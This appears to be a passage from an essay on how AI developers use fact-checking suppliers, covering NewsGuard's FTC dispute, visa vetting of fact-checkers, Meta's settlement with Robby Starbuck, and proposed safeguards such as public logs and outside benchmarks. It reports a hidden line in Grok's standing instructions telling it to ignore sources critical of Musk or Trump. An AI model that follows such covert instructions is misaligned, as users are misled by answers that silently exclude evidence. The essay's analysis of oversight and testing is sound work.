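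Publishers on the left and right have objected to their NewsGuard scores. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a suit by the left-leaning site Consortium News that a judge dismissed in March 2025, ruling that the ratings were protected opinion. The complaint also says that Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low score, urged Republican politicians and officials to act against NewsGuard. NewsGuard replies that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and that publishers can respond before it publishes a rating. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the ratings are fair, since the company could misjudge sites on either side.

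In May 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a 31-part legal demand for information going back to 2018. In September, the agency approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, on conditions that NewsGuard says prevent the merged company from using its ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for its journalism and that Newsmax had pressed for the wording of the merger condition.

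The FTC says it was protecting competition. If advertising agencies agree not to buy space on certain sites, the FTC (2025) said, publishers lose revenue and may have to offer readers less. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the agency, rejected the charge of retaliation in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. He wrote that NewsGuard was one of 17 organisations with outstanding demands, that staff had narrowed the request, and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published.

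The number of demands is some evidence against a personal vendetta, especially since some went to advertising agencies and trade associations. But the recipients also included other organisations that judge the media, such as the Global Disinformation Index, which rates the risk that news sites carry disinformation. Before he became chairman, Ferguson wrote that the Index and NewsGuard "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He says such statements set priorities for law enforcement, while NewsGuard treats them as evidence of his motive. This evidence doesn't rule out either reading.

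The FTC dropped its demand in April 2026 after settling with three other advertising groups, according to MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*. The merger condition remained. A judge refused to suspend it because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reports. Whether NewsGuard showed such harm is a separate question from whether the FTC retaliated. NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing in October the judges again asked how it had been harmed, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

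NewsGuard had handed over 41,183 pages by January 2026, and it said its legal expenses exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. Ferguson considers such expenses a normal part of any inquiry. Even if he is right, AI developers can see that hiring a corrections supplier that the government dislikes may bring trouble, so the supplier could lose its customers even if it changes none of its verdicts.

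### Visas, hidden instructions and a settlement

Governments can also pressure individual fact-checkers. Full Fact reports that in late 2025 the United States tightened its vetting of some skilled-worker visa applicants, looking for past work in fact-checking, content moderation or misinformation research. The government also denied visas to five people who worked on misinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, already lives in the United States and is challenging the decision in court. American officials have defended such measures as a response to foreign censorship of Americans. The vetting could make it harder for an American AI company to hire experienced fact-checkers from abroad, and could discourage people from entering the profession.

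An AI company's owner or staff can override fact-checkers more directly. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's standing instructions to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. If that account is accurate, Musk did not order the change, but one employee was able to exclude a category of evidence from the answers of a chatbot with millions of users, no matter how many accurate articles fact-checkers published.

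Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, gained influence over a model by suing Meta, whose chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, and he became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. Both said that Meta had made great progress on accuracy and bias since they began working together. Starbuck was entitled to a correction, but an advisory role goes much further than correcting a false statement about one person, and few other people wronged by a chatbot could negotiate one. An open appeals process would have let him get the statement corrected without giving him a say over answers on other subjects.

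### When the fact-checker is wrong

Independence protects a fact-checker's mistakes as well as its accurate work. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in 10,000 asks about a certain claim. If the developer relies on one organisation whose verdict is wrong, 100,000 people get a wrong answer. Some may be journalists who repeat it in articles, which then seem to confirm the verdict. The FTC's concern about advertising partly applies here too, because an unfair entry on a list that many companies use can affect a publisher at all of them.

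The developer can also misuse a correct verdict. In 2025, Full Fact found that a Google AI Overview had wrongly described an image as showing a black car wrapped around a tree. The image came from a video that supposedly showed the crash that killed the footballer Diogo Jota. Google's software had apparently matched it to a Full Fact article about different footage. Readers who noticed the mistake might have blamed Full Fact, which had no control over the match.

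Suppliers have commercial interests as well. NewsGuard regularly audits 11 leading chatbots and sells its own. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that the chatbot costs €8 a month in Europe and that NewsGuard shares revenue with participating publishers when the chatbot cites them. European publishers that help market it also get half the subscription revenue from the readers they bring in. NewsGuard therefore scores publishers that it may pay and tests companies that are both potential customers and competitors. This doesn't show that it has altered a score or an audit for money, but a developer that licensed its data should get someone else to check a sample of the ratings, especially those of NewsGuard's business partners.

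### Safeguards and their costs

Separating the verdict from its consequence lets fact-checkers say what is true without deciding what a model will do about it. Meta's program separated the two only partly, because fact-checkers knew which penalty each rating would bring. An AI developer could ask fact-checkers for a written finding, then decide whether the model should state the correction, express doubt or look for more evidence. But the developer could quietly ignore findings it dislikes. Published rules for acting on findings would make this harder, although if the rules were very rigid, fact-checkers would again be deciding the model's response when they chose a verdict.

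Using several fact-checkers reduces the damage any one of them can do. If three fact-checkers each get 2% of verdicts wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two of them will be wrong about the same claim only 0.12% of the time (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³). In practice, they may rely on the same faulty news report, and then the third opinion adds little. Checking every claim three times also reduces coverage, since a developer who can afford 300 checks could cover only 100 claims instead of 300. It would make sense to save the extra checks for claims that many people ask about or that could cause serious harm.

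Pooled funding makes it harder for a donor to punish one fact-checker. Several AI companies could pay into a fund, and a separate board could award grants. But if one donor provides 80% of the fund's income, its departure would ruin most of the grantees, whereas losing one of five equal donors would cut income by only 20%. Donors should therefore commit for a fixed term, perhaps five years, and give at least a year's notice before leaving. This would make a poor fact-checker harder to drop, so the contracts would need to allow termination for repeated errors or undisclosed conflicts of interest. Outside interests could also try to capture the board, since whoever appoints its members influences every grant.

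A public log would help outsiders spot interference. For each correction, it could record the claim, the supplier, the date, the verdict, whether the developer used it, and the reason if it did not. Suppose a developer overruled 30 of 1,000 verdicts. If the 30 were spread across many subjects, they might reflect ordinary disagreement, but if 25 concerned the developer's own products or politicians of one party, outsiders would have reason to ask for an explanation. The log could leave out private conversations. Keeping it would take staff time, and it would show propagandists which of their claims the model had repeated. It would also miss pressure applied earlier, such as an agreement never to check a certain politician, so the developer should also publish any limits on what can be checked.

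An outside appeals panel could hear complaints from people named in a verdict, from publishers and from users. Fact-checkers would no longer judge their own work, and a person like Starbuck would not need to sue. The Oversight Board's experience suggests that such a panel needs guaranteed funding and the right to demand data. It also needs to be quicker than the Board, which took four months to produce its opinion on community notes. Organised groups could flood the panel with complaints, so it would have to reject repetitive ones without shutting out people who lack a lawyer. The panel could require the developer to correct or remove a disputed entry, but the developer would still decide the exact wording of answers.

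Dated, reversible entries limit how long a mistake lasts. They work well when a model looks up corrections, but much less well once a developer has trained the model on them. Reversibility also makes an accurate entry as easy to withdraw under political pressure as a wrong one. The supplier should therefore keep old versions public and record who requested each change and what new evidence justified it.

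### Final control and an outside test

Even with these safeguards, AI developers have good reasons to keep the final say over what their models tell users. They may be sued for a false answer, as Meta was, and fact-checkers usually cannot see the conversation in which the model will use a verdict. A developer may also learn before the supplier that a verdict is outdated, or suspect that a government has captured the supplier. A contract that forced the model to repeat every verdict would remove one of the few defences against a bad supplier.

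A developer can use the same power to suppress an accurate correction, which is the best argument for having outsiders test its model's answers. Full Fact is building a benchmark that scores models on factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratic questions. It began collecting answers from leading models every day in January 2026 and had more than 11,000 by its June report. It argues that most existing benchmarks come from AI companies or from academics without fact-checking expertise, and that they test models only once and rarely include politically disputed claims. Daily tests make interference easier to detect because, if a company changed its model's instructions overnight, Full Fact could compare the answers from before and after.

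No single score would be enough. As one measure of consistency, Full Fact counted the new web addresses each model cited when asked the same question every day. Over three weeks, Grok averaged 1.7 a day and ChatGPT 1.8, while three Gemini models averaged 3.0 to 3.4. A stable set of sources may mean that a model has found the best ones, or that someone has instructed it to ignore the others. Full Fact acknowledges that consistency can conflict with accuracy and plans to combine all five qualities.

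Full Fact has an interest in the results, since it publishes fact-checks and wants chatbots to use them. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a rival test with 12,542 responses from four chatbots. The test uses proprietary technology to estimate how a bipartisan group of experts would judge those responses. The experts' political mix may reassure people who distrust fact-checkers, but outsiders can't fully examine a proprietary method. Developers would learn most from both tests, provided that neither organisation grades a model it supplies with corrections. Each organisation would also need to keep some of its questions secret, so that developers couldn't prepare their models for them, and let an outside auditor check those questions for bias.
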